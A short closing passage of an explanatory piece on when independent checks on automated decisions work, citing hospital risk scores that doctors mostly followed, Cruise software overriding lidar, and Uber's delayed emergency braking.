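| An independent check | Likely to help if it can stop the car | Doctors made little difference | Worked only after years of use |

An independent check helps only if it has enough information and can change the decision. The hospital's doctors could overrule the scores but mostly followed them. Cruise's lidar provided the right information, but the software could override it. Allowing any one sensor to stop the car would have prevented that crash, but it would also cause more of the false alarms that led Uber to delay its emergency braking.
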